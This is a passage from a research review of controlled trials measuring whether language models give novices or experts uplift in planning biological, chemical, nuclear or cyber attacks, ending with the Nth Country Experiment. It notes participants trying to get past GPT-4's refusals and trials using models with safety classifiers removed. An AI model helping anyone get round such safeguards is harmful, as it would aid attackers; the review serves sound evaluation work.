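Mouton and colleagues divided 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, into 15 "cells" of three. Each cell played a group planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The cells had seven weeks to write their plans, and each member could work for up to 80 hours. Every cell could search the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models, labeled LLM A and LLM B.

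Twelve of the 15 teams were "red cells". The organisers wanted each one to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. A red cell was therefore a small version of a full expert panel, though its members weren't necessarily leading specialists. Three red cells worked on each of four scenarios, one with the internet alone, one with LLM A and one with LLM B.

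Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root. A plan with 3 for both gets 3, while a plan with 5 for one and 1 for the other gets 2.2. As in Kremer's model, a team can't fully make up for weakness in one field with strength in another.

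The red cells averaged 3.52 without an AI and 3.30 with one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect, calculated roughly from the published figures, runs from about −1.2 to 0.8 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

This controlled result applies only to full panels. The red cells scored far below the maximum, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain it. The panels may not have needed the help. One red cell told the researchers that LLM A "just saves time" and that its members could "go into a paper and get 90 percent" of what they needed. Those members could understand the paper themselves, but a team without a biologist might have found the same help much more valuable, or been unable to use it at all.

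The lack of a gain may also be due to the models. LLM A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet, and LLM B's users spent time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues add that the red cells may have lacked the expertise to emulate real attackers accurately, the opposite of the usual worry about expert panels.

Differences between the teams made any effect of the AI harder to see. In one scenario, the cell without an AI spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and the two cells with an AI outscored it by 0.38 and 1.23 points. Because each scenario had only one control cell, the effect of an uncooperative team could be mistaken for uplift from the AI.

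### The crimson and black cells

The other three cells lacked some of the usual expertise, and all worked on the same scenario. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black cell" was highly experienced with language models but not with biology or operations. All three were stripped teams, so nobody had to pretend not to know something. The table compares their results with those of the red cells that worked on that scenario.

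| Cell | AI | Biology | Operations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | None | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
| Red | LLM A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Red | LLM B | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | LLM A | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Crimson | LLM B | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Black | LLM B | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

The crimson cells' combined scores were the lowest and third lowest of all 15, and the black cell's was the highest. (The published marks for the crimson cell with LLM B are inconsistent, since 3.00 and 1.25 would combine to 1.94, but it comes last either way.)

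No crimson or black cell worked with the internet alone, so the experiment can't show that an AI is useless to people who lack biology expertise unless they know how to prompt it, though these scores might suggest that. Mouton and colleagues compare all three crimson and black cells with the red cell that had no AI, but that cell differed from them in both its members and its tools.

Comparing cells that had the same model is a little better. Among the cells with LLM A, crimson scored 0.25 points below red. Among those with LLM B, crimson scored 1.99 points below red, and black scored 2.00 points above red. But these are differences in absolute success, and all of them could have arisen even if neither model helped anyone.

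No plan can score below 1, so the crimson scores limit the possible uplift. LLM A can't have raised its crimson cell's score by more than 1.12 points, and LLM B can't have raised the other's by more than 0.25 (or 0.94, if the separate marks are the correct ones). In this exercise, the models did not turn people with operational experience into competent planners of a biological attack. The black cell could have gained up to 4.24 points, so the minimum score barely limits its possible uplift.

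We also can't separate the effect of a missing skill from the habits of the three people in a cell, because there were only one or two cells of each type. The red cell using LLM A scored lower on biology than the crimson cell using LLM A, even though the organisers wanted every red cell to include someone with biological experience. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the red cell neglected the biology to concentrate on operations.

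Comparing the two types of cell also doesn't isolate any single kind of knowledge, because they differed in more than one skill. A crimson cell lacked both knowledge of biology and experience with AI, so either gap could explain its poor plan. The black cell had experience with AI but lacked the crimson cells' operational background.

The black cell's plan was marked differently from the others. The organisers added the cell after seeing that the red cells were struggling to get useful help from the models, and it started and finished later. Only four experts marked its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. A typical reduction would have brought the black cell's mark down to about 4.7, below the best red cell's 5.11, although that red cell had a biologically easier scenario. The black cell's plan would still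 have been the best for its own scenario.

The AI seems to have contributed little to the black cell's success. After studying the cell's conversations with the model and consulting its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of the plan mainly to careful reading of published research. The cell also earned the highest operational mark of all 15 without relying on the model for its main operational ideas.

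The black cell's result is a problem for anyone who hopes to imitate an attacker without expertise by leaving experts off the team. Three capable researchers with up to 240 hours between them could evidently learn much of what the organisers had tried to exclude. A team chosen to lack a kind of knowledge may acquire a fair amount of it by the last day, with or without an AI.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a team appeared to matter more than whether it had an AI. Their scores fit that conclusion, but there were too few crimson and black cells to tell which part of a team's make-up mattered. Even for the red cells, they estimate that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times larger.

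### Biologists and students at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that had the controls RAND's crimson and black cells lacked. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants worked individually on five tasks covering five stages in creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

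These are the average gains from having GPT-4, in points on a ten-point scale:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts gained more on both measures. Taken at face value, this means a panel of biologists would overstate the AI's benefit to students rather than hide it.

But none of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for running many tests. The gap between the cohorts is even less certain than the gains, because it combines the random error from all four groups. If scores varied about equally in each group, the 0.63-point gap in accuracy gains is about half as many standard errors from zero as the experts' gain. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, partly because its students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

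The cohorts also used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI would release it only to vetted people under supervision at a secure site. The students had the standard version, and some spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its refusals. A keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The research version also gave longer answers with more figures and sources (some invented), which may have raised the experts' completeness scores in particular.

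It is hard to say how much of the experts' advantage came from the better model. Refusals don't always hinder testers much when they can also search the internet. At RAND, red cells with LLM A averaged 3.64 and those with LLM B averaged 2.96, even though LLM A refused more, but this difference could be due to chance. The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in more than their refusals, and only a trial that gave both cohorts the same version could have separated the effect of the model from that of expertise.

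The marking may also have favoured the experts. Participants who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task, because a real attempt would already have failed. If GPT-4 gave a student a correct advanced step but the student had left out the basic one before it, the AI's help would not show up in the student's score. This is a sensible way to measure whether a real attempt would succeed, but it means people who already know the basics can gain more points from the same advice.

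The students had the advantage of more regular experience with language models. About half used them every day, whereas very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, although the groups were too small to rule one out. The experts asked more detailed questions, as we would expect from people who are better at elicitation in their own field.

The results also varied by task. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, even though the students' average gain across all five was only a quarter of a point. If those two tasks represent real steps where students are weak, the average across all steps would understate how much the AI could help with them. But with about 25 people in each group, a result on a single task could easily be due to chance.

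Both cohorts had studied biology, so the trial compared people with more and less knowledge of the same field. OpenAI required even the students to have taken a basic biology course, but a biologist attempting a computer intrusion has not taken an equivalent course in computer security.

### Meta's hackers and planners

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, found the opposite pattern in computer intrusion. They recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person had an hour to attempt a simulated attack using search engines but no AI, then another hour to attempt a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

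With the AI, the less experienced group completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about 9 minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than 2 minutes per phase. Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and nobody in the less experienced group finished a whole challenge with or without the AI.

Comparing people with themselves avoids RAND's problem of unusual teams, but everyone worked in the same order, so participants may have done better the second time because of what they learned in the first hour. Beginners usually learn more from an hour's practice than experts do, so practice alone could have produced some or all of the 22%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also mention factors that would make the AI look worse, such as some second sessions running into scheduled meetings, which put people under greater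 time pressure.

The percentages are also hard to compare between groups. To use invented numbers, if the less experienced people completed an average of one phase without the AI and the experts completed three, a 22% change would be 0.22 of a phase for the less experienced people, and a 6% change would be 0.18 of a phase for the experts. The changes would still be in opposite directions, but both would be tiny.

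Participants' opinions of the AI also differed by experience. Less experienced people said the AI reduced their mental effort and made them feel they were learning faster. Experts gave more mixed reports, and one joked that the AI was "as bad as I am" at the challenges. Testers' ratings, like the ones Anthropic collected for Mythos 5.1, may therefore depend on the rater's expertise as well as on the model.

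Meta also tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial of low-skill pairs and moderate-skill pairs, some with the AI and others with only the internet. It found no significant uplift. Because the trial used two skill levels and a control, it was better designed than RAND's to show whom the AI helps. But the overall result doesn't show whether one skill level gained more than the other, and a gain at one level could have partly offset a loss at the other.

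### More recent studies

The recent studies tell us more about people with little training than about how their gains compare with those of experts. Gupta and colleagues' list of eleven studies includes three from 2026, and all three gave the AI to people with little training in the field. OpenAI's is the only study on the list whose entry names both experts and students. (The list omits Meta's trials, so it isn't complete.)

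Developers' danger thresholds are part of the reason studies test a narrow range of skill. Gupta and colleagues explain that most safety frameworks ask whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and they argue that testing experts would not inform that decision. Where they set a minimum level of training, they did so because they thought people below it couldn't act on the model's instructions. Limiting skill this way makes sense for studying one kind of attacker, but it can't show whether uplift rises or falls outside the range tested.

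*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Leading specialists may have little left to learn from it. If AI helps people between these extremes most, a trial that compares only experts and complete beginners could find equal gains in both groups and miss the larger gains in between.

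Studies that recruit people from several backgrounds don't always allow a comparison between them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes 10 people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience. The first group did written and multiple-choice tasks while the second did coding tasks, so any difference between their gains could come from the tasks instead of the people. The study also compares novices with experts, but it does not list a group of experts who used the AI, so it can't show how much the AI would have helped them.

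Research on hacking competitions gives clearer evidence about elicitation. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 chat messages from a live contest where participants could use an AI assistant. People with more expertise tended to write better prompts with more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. OpenAI had noticed a similar difference between its biologists and students. But better prompts don't guarantee more uplift, since an expert may get help with something she could have done anyway. Meta's security experts presumably knew what to ask, but they had no measurable uplift.

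Some recent trials measure a different kind of gain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological threat, relying entirely on either an unreleased version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3 already does, but it can't measure uplift over the internet because nobody worked without an AI. One unusual participant also had a large effect on the results, always a risk with so few people. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Low scores from both groups could support that conclusion, but similar scores alone could not.

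### Who gained more?

Of the trials described here, only OpenAI's trial and Meta's hacking trial give separate uplift figures for experts and less skilled people on an attack-related task. Their results differ on which group gained more. The different versions of GPT-4 and the fixed order of Meta's sessions could explain the difference, so neither result is strong evidence about whether testing with experts hides how much the AI helps.

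| Study | Who took part | Did each group have a control? | Which way the difference ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, red cells | Teams meant to combine strategy, biology and AI experience | Yes, four cells with only the internet | Slightly lower scores with the AI, not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues, crimson cells | Two teams with operational experience only | No | Scored below the red cells in the same scenario; uplift unknown but small at most |
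| Mouton and colleagues, black cell | One team experienced with AI but not with biology or operations | No | Highest score, with lighter marking; uplift unknown |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists and 50 students | Yes, but the cohorts had different versions of the AI | Experts gained more; no gain significant after correction |
| Wan and colleagues | 31 security experts and 31 other technical staff | Yes, their own earlier attempt without the AI | Less experienced people improved and experts did slightly worse; neither change significant |
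| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, attack planning | Pairs with low or moderate skill | Compared with pairs that had only the internet | No significant uplift overall |

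## Do novices give a truer measure?

Novices don't have to pretend to lack expertise, so what they achieve with only the internet is a real baseline. An expert's baseline depends on how well she can pretend. Novices' results with the AI are harder to interpret, because a novice may ask a capable model poor questions, believe its mistakes, or give up on something that a determined attacker would finish. Four trials published since late 2025 show how much these problems matter.

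### Better than experts, worse than the model alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the largest gain, from a trial run mainly by Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked through eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), with or without access to several leading models from mid-2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

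People with the models did better than people without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of its probability. Their accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%, which is still a large gain.

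The eighth benchmark shows how much the baseline matters. The organisers gave everyone the research paper the task was based on, and the two groups scored about the same (0.58 without the models and 0.53 with them). Much of the AI's help might otherwise have been finding that paper. This result is less reliable than the others because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

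Experts working without AI had already attempted four of the benchmarks, and novices with AI beat them on three. On one test of practical work with pathogens, the novices averaged 0.413 and the experts 0.310. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison doesn't show that AI made novices as capable as experts given the same time.

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who had models to help them. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 0.492 and the novices scored 0.253. The comparison slightly favors the models because the best one was picked afterwards, and the novices couldn't have known which one to trust. The clearest exception was a set of very hard short-answer questions, on which the novices scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211. A few participants had found questions from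 that set online, which may have raised the novices' score.

Ten people supplied all the answers for six of the eight benchmarks. Over two months, they alternated between tasks with the models and tasks without them. This compares each person with themselves, but what someone learned from a model in one task could help them in the next task without it. All ten were also slightly more experienced by the end. Both effects would probably make the AI's measured help too small.

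### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston and gave them access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together stood in for a sensitive biological procedure. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

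In a randomized trial, 76 people had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. On the main measure, four people with the AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out that the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

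Several other results favour the AI:

- In the core task that most people completed, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished about six days sooner.
- Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these more people with the AI got through.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that the AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

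The researchers built the pooled model after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance. Its best estimate is that there was a modest benefit. It doesn't rule out no benefit, but it makes a gain of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for these people and these models.

If the three core tasks were independent and the AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain was only 1.32 times, probably partly because the AI helped with some tasks more than others and the same able people tended to succeed at everything. Multiplying gains from separate tasks can therefore overestimate the gain for a whole chain.

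The organisers' planning figures are the best argument in this trial for using real novices. The organisers expected 53% of people to manage the cell-growing task without AI, and 55% did. Their estimates for the other two core tasks were far too high, even though they had consulted experts and run pilots, so they expected nearly three times as many people to complete all three without AI as actually did. They overestimated beginners and misjudged which tasks would stop them, much like the trainee teachers who were wrong about which mathematics problems were hard. An expert playing a novice would probably have acted on the same misjudgements.

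The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with experience of this kind of laboratory work, attempted a routine three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

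The final difference is therefore one person. Even the gap on the first attempt would occur by chance about one time in four if ChatGPT made no difference. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group's results overstate what novices can do with the internet alone.

The pilot's organisers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. Hong and colleagues had such a task, but their main result shows that if almost nobody can finish it with AI either, the trial can detect only a very large effect. Their count of completed steps was more informative than their count of people who finished.

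### Attack plans from people with one science course

Gupta and colleagues defined novices more precisely in the other large trial, which tested planning. In the chemical and biological fields, participants had to have passed at least one college-level course in the subject or a related one, but could not have completed a major or minor in it. The radiological field had similar limits, except that the course had to cover radiation. In the nuclear field, participants needed no relevant courses and could have taken at most two, because that scenario concerned smuggling, which no science degree teaches.

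The attacker personas set the means as well as the motive. In three fields, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500, and in the nuclear field a smuggler with $75,000. The organisers also chose the weapon and the target. This made the plans easier to compare, but it meant participants didn't make a choice that matters in real cases. Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemistry when biology failed, and Breivik used weapons he could handle. The study can't show whether a model would help attackers choose a plan that suits their skills.

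It measured two kinds of gain. One group wrote plans with the model, and the organisers compared these with plans written without it. Another group wrote plans without the model, then spent four hours on a second day revising them with it. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second measure includes any improvement due to the extra four hours alone. In at least one field, both effects were statistically significant, but one was positive and the other negative.

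Technical and operational graders could also disagree. The technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start an average 28% chance of being carried out as planned, and revised plans 17%. The operational experts gave revised plans 28% and those written with the model from the start 21%. These figures measure absolute success, but they show that a study with one panel of graders, or one way of using the model, could have reached a different conclusion.

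A gain counted as material only if it was large enough in both new and revised plans. The radiological field was the only one that passed, but the study's text describes a significant gain there only in new plans.

The rule that a gain must cover a tenth of the scale also makes it hard for novices to show uplift on some measures. The technical experts gave biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the gain would have been 7 points, short of the required 10. A rise from 1% to 7% would not have counted either, although it is a sevenfold increase. The model could have qualified on other measures, such as accuracy or completeness, but a fixed number of points is a demanding test of whether an AI makes novices more dangerous, because they start so low.

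### Would experts inflate the gain or shrink it?

Gupta and colleagues expected experts' existing skill to inflate the measured effect, but according to the ceiling argument, that skill would shrink it. Each prediction is correct for a different kind of measurement.

In Gupta's framework, the test for material uplift has a control group, so existing skill alone wouldn't inflate the result. Another test, of whether plans written with the model look reliable enough to worry about, has no control group and compares the plans with the historical success rate of real plots. Experts could write plans that passed this test even if the model had contributed nothing. A model must meet all the framework's criteria to count as providing uplift, and admitting experts would make this one much easier to meet.

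Even with a control group, experts could gain more through better elicitation, as OpenAI's biologists may have done. The result also depends on people's odds of completing a task without AI, even if the AI triples everyone's odds and so helps novices and experts equally in that sense.

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 56% | 26 | 1.9 |
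| 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 1.03 |

Adding experts to a trial of novices can raise or lower the average gain in percentage points. The average rises if the baseline success rates are 1% for novices and 50% for experts, and falls if they are 30% and 95%. Measured as a ratio, the gain shrinks in both cases. The ceiling argument therefore works best for tasks that experts nearly always complete. The inflation argument is more plausible for tasks that are hard for experts and close to impossible for everyone else, as many steps in a serious attack presumably are.

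A trial that recruits both novices and experts and reports their results separately would show which effect was larger. Excluding experts means having to assume the answer.

### Weak questions and unnoticed mistakes

A novice's score with the AI depends on the novice's skill at elicitation as well as the information the model can provide. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before the trial, including exercises with images. Yet 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to the OpenAI or Google models, and the organisers couldn't check uploads to Anthropic's. Some people hardly used the models. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

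Using the AI more doesn't seem to have helped. In the cell-growing task, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

One core task depended on choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the control group, but was no quicker to order the correct materials. An experienced biologist might have noticed the errors before ordering. While the organisers were preparing the Los Alamos pilot, an early version of the assistant, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The advice confused the volunteers, but someone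 who knew the machine would have ignored it.

Novices can also reject good advice. In the Scale AI trial, 83% of the participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some presumably replaced a model's correct answer with a wrong one of their own. Novices can't easily tell when to trust the AI more. Doing so would have raised these participants' scores on the benchmarks, but in Hong's laboratory it could have led to more orders for the wrong materials.

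Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they said they were completely certain, they scored only about 0.45 on average with AI and 0.35 without it. If 0.45 were the chance of being right at each step, someone who was certain about three independent steps would be right about all three only 9% of the time. An attacker working through a long chain of steps might lose weeks of work before discovering the mistake.

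More training would help with some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting these evaluations, says that participants may not realise they can send a model photographs of an experiment. Most of the practitioners interviewed for the standard thought that participants in safety tests should have some AI training or already know the tools.

How much training participants should get depends on whom they are meant to represent. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. One said that a person who had never used generative AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs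 to know how well people will use it by then, but most trials with novices are better suited to measuring how well people use AI now.

The model's score when it works alone roughly indicates how much novices might still improve. On the molecular biology test, novices scored 0.253 and models scored 0.492, so novices could almost have doubled their score by using the models better. People may learn to do this, or developers may build tools that require less skill. In either case, the novices' 2025 results would underestimate the help available to similar people later.

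### People who don't need to succeed

Most of the people who answered written questions in the Scale AI trial were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The organisers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. They also had little reason to keep working on a hard question. Hong and colleagues also paid by the hour, but added a bonus for completing the protocol. The Los Alamos team considers using payment to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warns that it could attract people who mainly want the money.

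Gupta and colleagues used personas for this purpose, along with facilitators who checked on participants and made sure their plans were complete. A persona, a page about an attacker's life, can give someone a goal but can't make them care about the outcome. The facilitators may have kept some participants working who would otherwise have stopped. The sessions for new plans lasted six hours, and the graders had instructions not to penalise brief notes, because a real attacker could spend weeks or months filling in the details.

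It isn't obvious whether low motivation makes uplift look larger or smaller. The Los Alamos paper describes a hypothetical, highly dedicated attacker who has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. We can compare this attacker with one who has a 50% chance of giving up after each failure, assuming that the AI doubles the chance of success on each attempt from 5% to 10%.

| | Eventual success without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
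|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up after half of failures | 9.5% | 18% | 9 | 1.9 |
| Gives up after 1% of failures | 84% | 92% | 8 | 1.1 |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that nobody runs out of money or gets arrested. On those assumptions, a trial with half-hearted participants gives about the right percentage-point gain, but it badly underestimates absolute success and exaggerates the ratio. Dedicated attackers are dangerous mainly because they persist, and the AI makes less relative difference to them.

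Motivation could also affect what the AI appears to help with. In Hong's trial, the people with AI were more likely to start tasks. That may benefit a student who doesn't know where to begin, but a determined attacker would probably have started anyway. A trial with less determined recruits would then overstate how much the AI helps such an attacker.

Recruits differ from attackers in other ways. As Paskov and colleagues note, researchers cannot recruit malicious actors for a trial, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, usually whichever they can reach. In Hong's trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. Gupta and colleagues recruited through professors, student mailing lists and social media. Volunteers who agree to spend two months in a laboratory, or a day writing an attack plan, are probably more curious and organised than average, but there is no good evidence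 on whether that makes them more or less like attackers.

A trial's rules can also make its conditions differ from those a real novice would face. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and banned participants from studying the tasks at home. These rules helped isolate the AI's effect, and only four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to using AI for help. But a real novice could ask a friend, join a forum or spend every evening reading. Doing so would raise the baseline and might leave less for the AI to add. It might also give the novice enough knowledge to use the AI well.

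### A novice in what?

A person is a novice only in relation to a particular subject, and the four trials drew the line in different places.

| Trial | What participants had to lack | What they could still know |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Experience of complex biological experiments | Programming, prompting and red teaming |
| Hong and colleagues | More than two weeks' hands-on practice in the main techniques | Biology from university courses |
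| Los Alamos pilot | Laboratory experience in biology | Any other speciality at a national laboratory |
| Gupta and colleagues | A completed major or minor in the field tested | Unrelated subjects, up to professional level |

Half of Hong's participants came from biological fields, so many had probably studied the theory behind the work they were learning to do. Someone with a degree in English would start with much less relevant knowledge. Both count as novices because the trial was about practical skill. In Gupta's study, a professional penetration tester who had once passed a chemistry course could have qualified as a chemical novice.

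The Scale AI trial shows how skilled a "novice" can be. It required programming experience for its coding tasks, and its novices ranged, according to the paper, from science students to expert red teamers. Even the group described as having no scientific or technical background included a computer science student and someone who had studied computer networking. These people were beginners in biology, but some may have been far better than a typical attacker at getting answers from a model.

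For a harm that needs only biology, knowledge of computing matters mainly because it may help someone use the AI. For a chain that crosses domains, it can also change how much the AI raises a person's chance of completing the chain. Suppose two people each have a 0.1 chance of completing the biological step. One is an intrusion specialist, with a 0.8 chance at the intrusion step and 0.1 at the financial one, while the other has 0.1 at every step. If the AI raises each 0.1 to 0.5, a biology trial would record the same uplift for both people. But the specialist's chance of completing the whole chain would rise by 0.192, as the biologist's did in the earlier example, and the other person's by only 0.124.

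None of the four trials selected people for skill in a second domain of an attack, except that the Scale AI trial selected for programming, which its coding tasks required. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants about their degree, their courses in the relevant field, their military and organisational affiliations and their experience with language models. Hong and colleagues recorded only broad fields of study, so a computer security student and a geologist would both count as non-biological science. Adding a few questions about programming, security work and finance would take little effort, and the answers would at least show whether a trial's novices lacked expertise in every domain of the chain or only in the one that the organisers had tested.

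## What do single-domain participants and stripped teams offer?

A trial of single-domain participants would recruit people skilled in one part of a harm chain and untrained in the others. Stripped teams such as RAND's crimson and black cells rely on the same idea, but there were only three of those cells, and all worked with an AI. The US government had tried similar approaches decades earlier on problems unrelated to language models.

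### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, wanted to know how hard it would be for the next country, the "Nth country", to design one without access to secrets. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the aim as finding out whether "a few capable physicists" who were unfamiliar with such weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

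The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their research had been in areas of physics other than weapons design, such as the behaviour of matter at low temperatures. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) lists several subjects important to weapons design in which none of the three had any training.

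The physicists could read anything unclassified, but they worked inside the laboratory's fence among weapons designers, so it was hard to keep them from picking up hints. The laboratory made them put every technical question to the supervising committee in writing and gave them written answers, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the wrong track. Staff who ran calculations or experiments for them had orders to volunteer nothing. Dobson and colleagues compare these staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

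When Dobson and Selden briefed officials on their work after finishing the design, Frank still warned the audience not to reveal or imply anything classified in their questions, because the laboratory wanted to keep the two men in their "unclassified" state.

They submitted the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, reports that a weapon built from it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. The laboratory therefore showed that people without weapons experience could do the design work from public sources.

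The physicists had talent and support, though they lacked secrets and experience. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use Livermore's computers and technical staff. Unlike the scientists who built the first bombs, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

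The experiment also covered only one step of a chain, because its organisers deliberately left out producing the nuclear material and building the weapon. The National Security Archive describes access to the material as still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. One team's success is weak evidence of how often such teams would succeed, since it is statistically compatible with any rate from about 3% to 100%.

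The isolation made the team weaker than a real one in some ways. Frank notes that the physicists could not explain and defend their ideas before a larger group of equally talented colleagues. The physicists admitted that, early on, they had postponed some requests and never made others because they didn't want to look foolish. Both problems matter for tests of AI, because people may ask a language model questions they would be embarrassed to ask a senior weapons designer, and its answers often include things they didn't ask about. A team with an AI could therefore gain some of what Livermore's rules took away, even if the AI knew nothing beyond what was in the library.

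Two Livermore reviewers, Eby and Germain, raised a different objection. The physicists had chosen the harder of two approaches, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. The reviewers thought this was a logical choice for a scientist, but pointed out that a government might care more about quick results. Although the physicists lacked a weapons designer's knowledge, they still chose between problems the way researchers do.

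In AI testing terms, Livermore measured a baseline of what a stripped team could do with public sources. It had no second team with extra help for comparison.

### Young engineers and missile defence

The US missile-defence programme repeatedly recruited people for their lack of expertise. In 1992, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, worried that the programme was neglecting relatively simple ways of defeating its defences. In response, the programme set up the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, or CHOP. CHOP gave each problem to about half a dozen young officers and government civilians with recent engineering degrees but no special knowledge of the subject.

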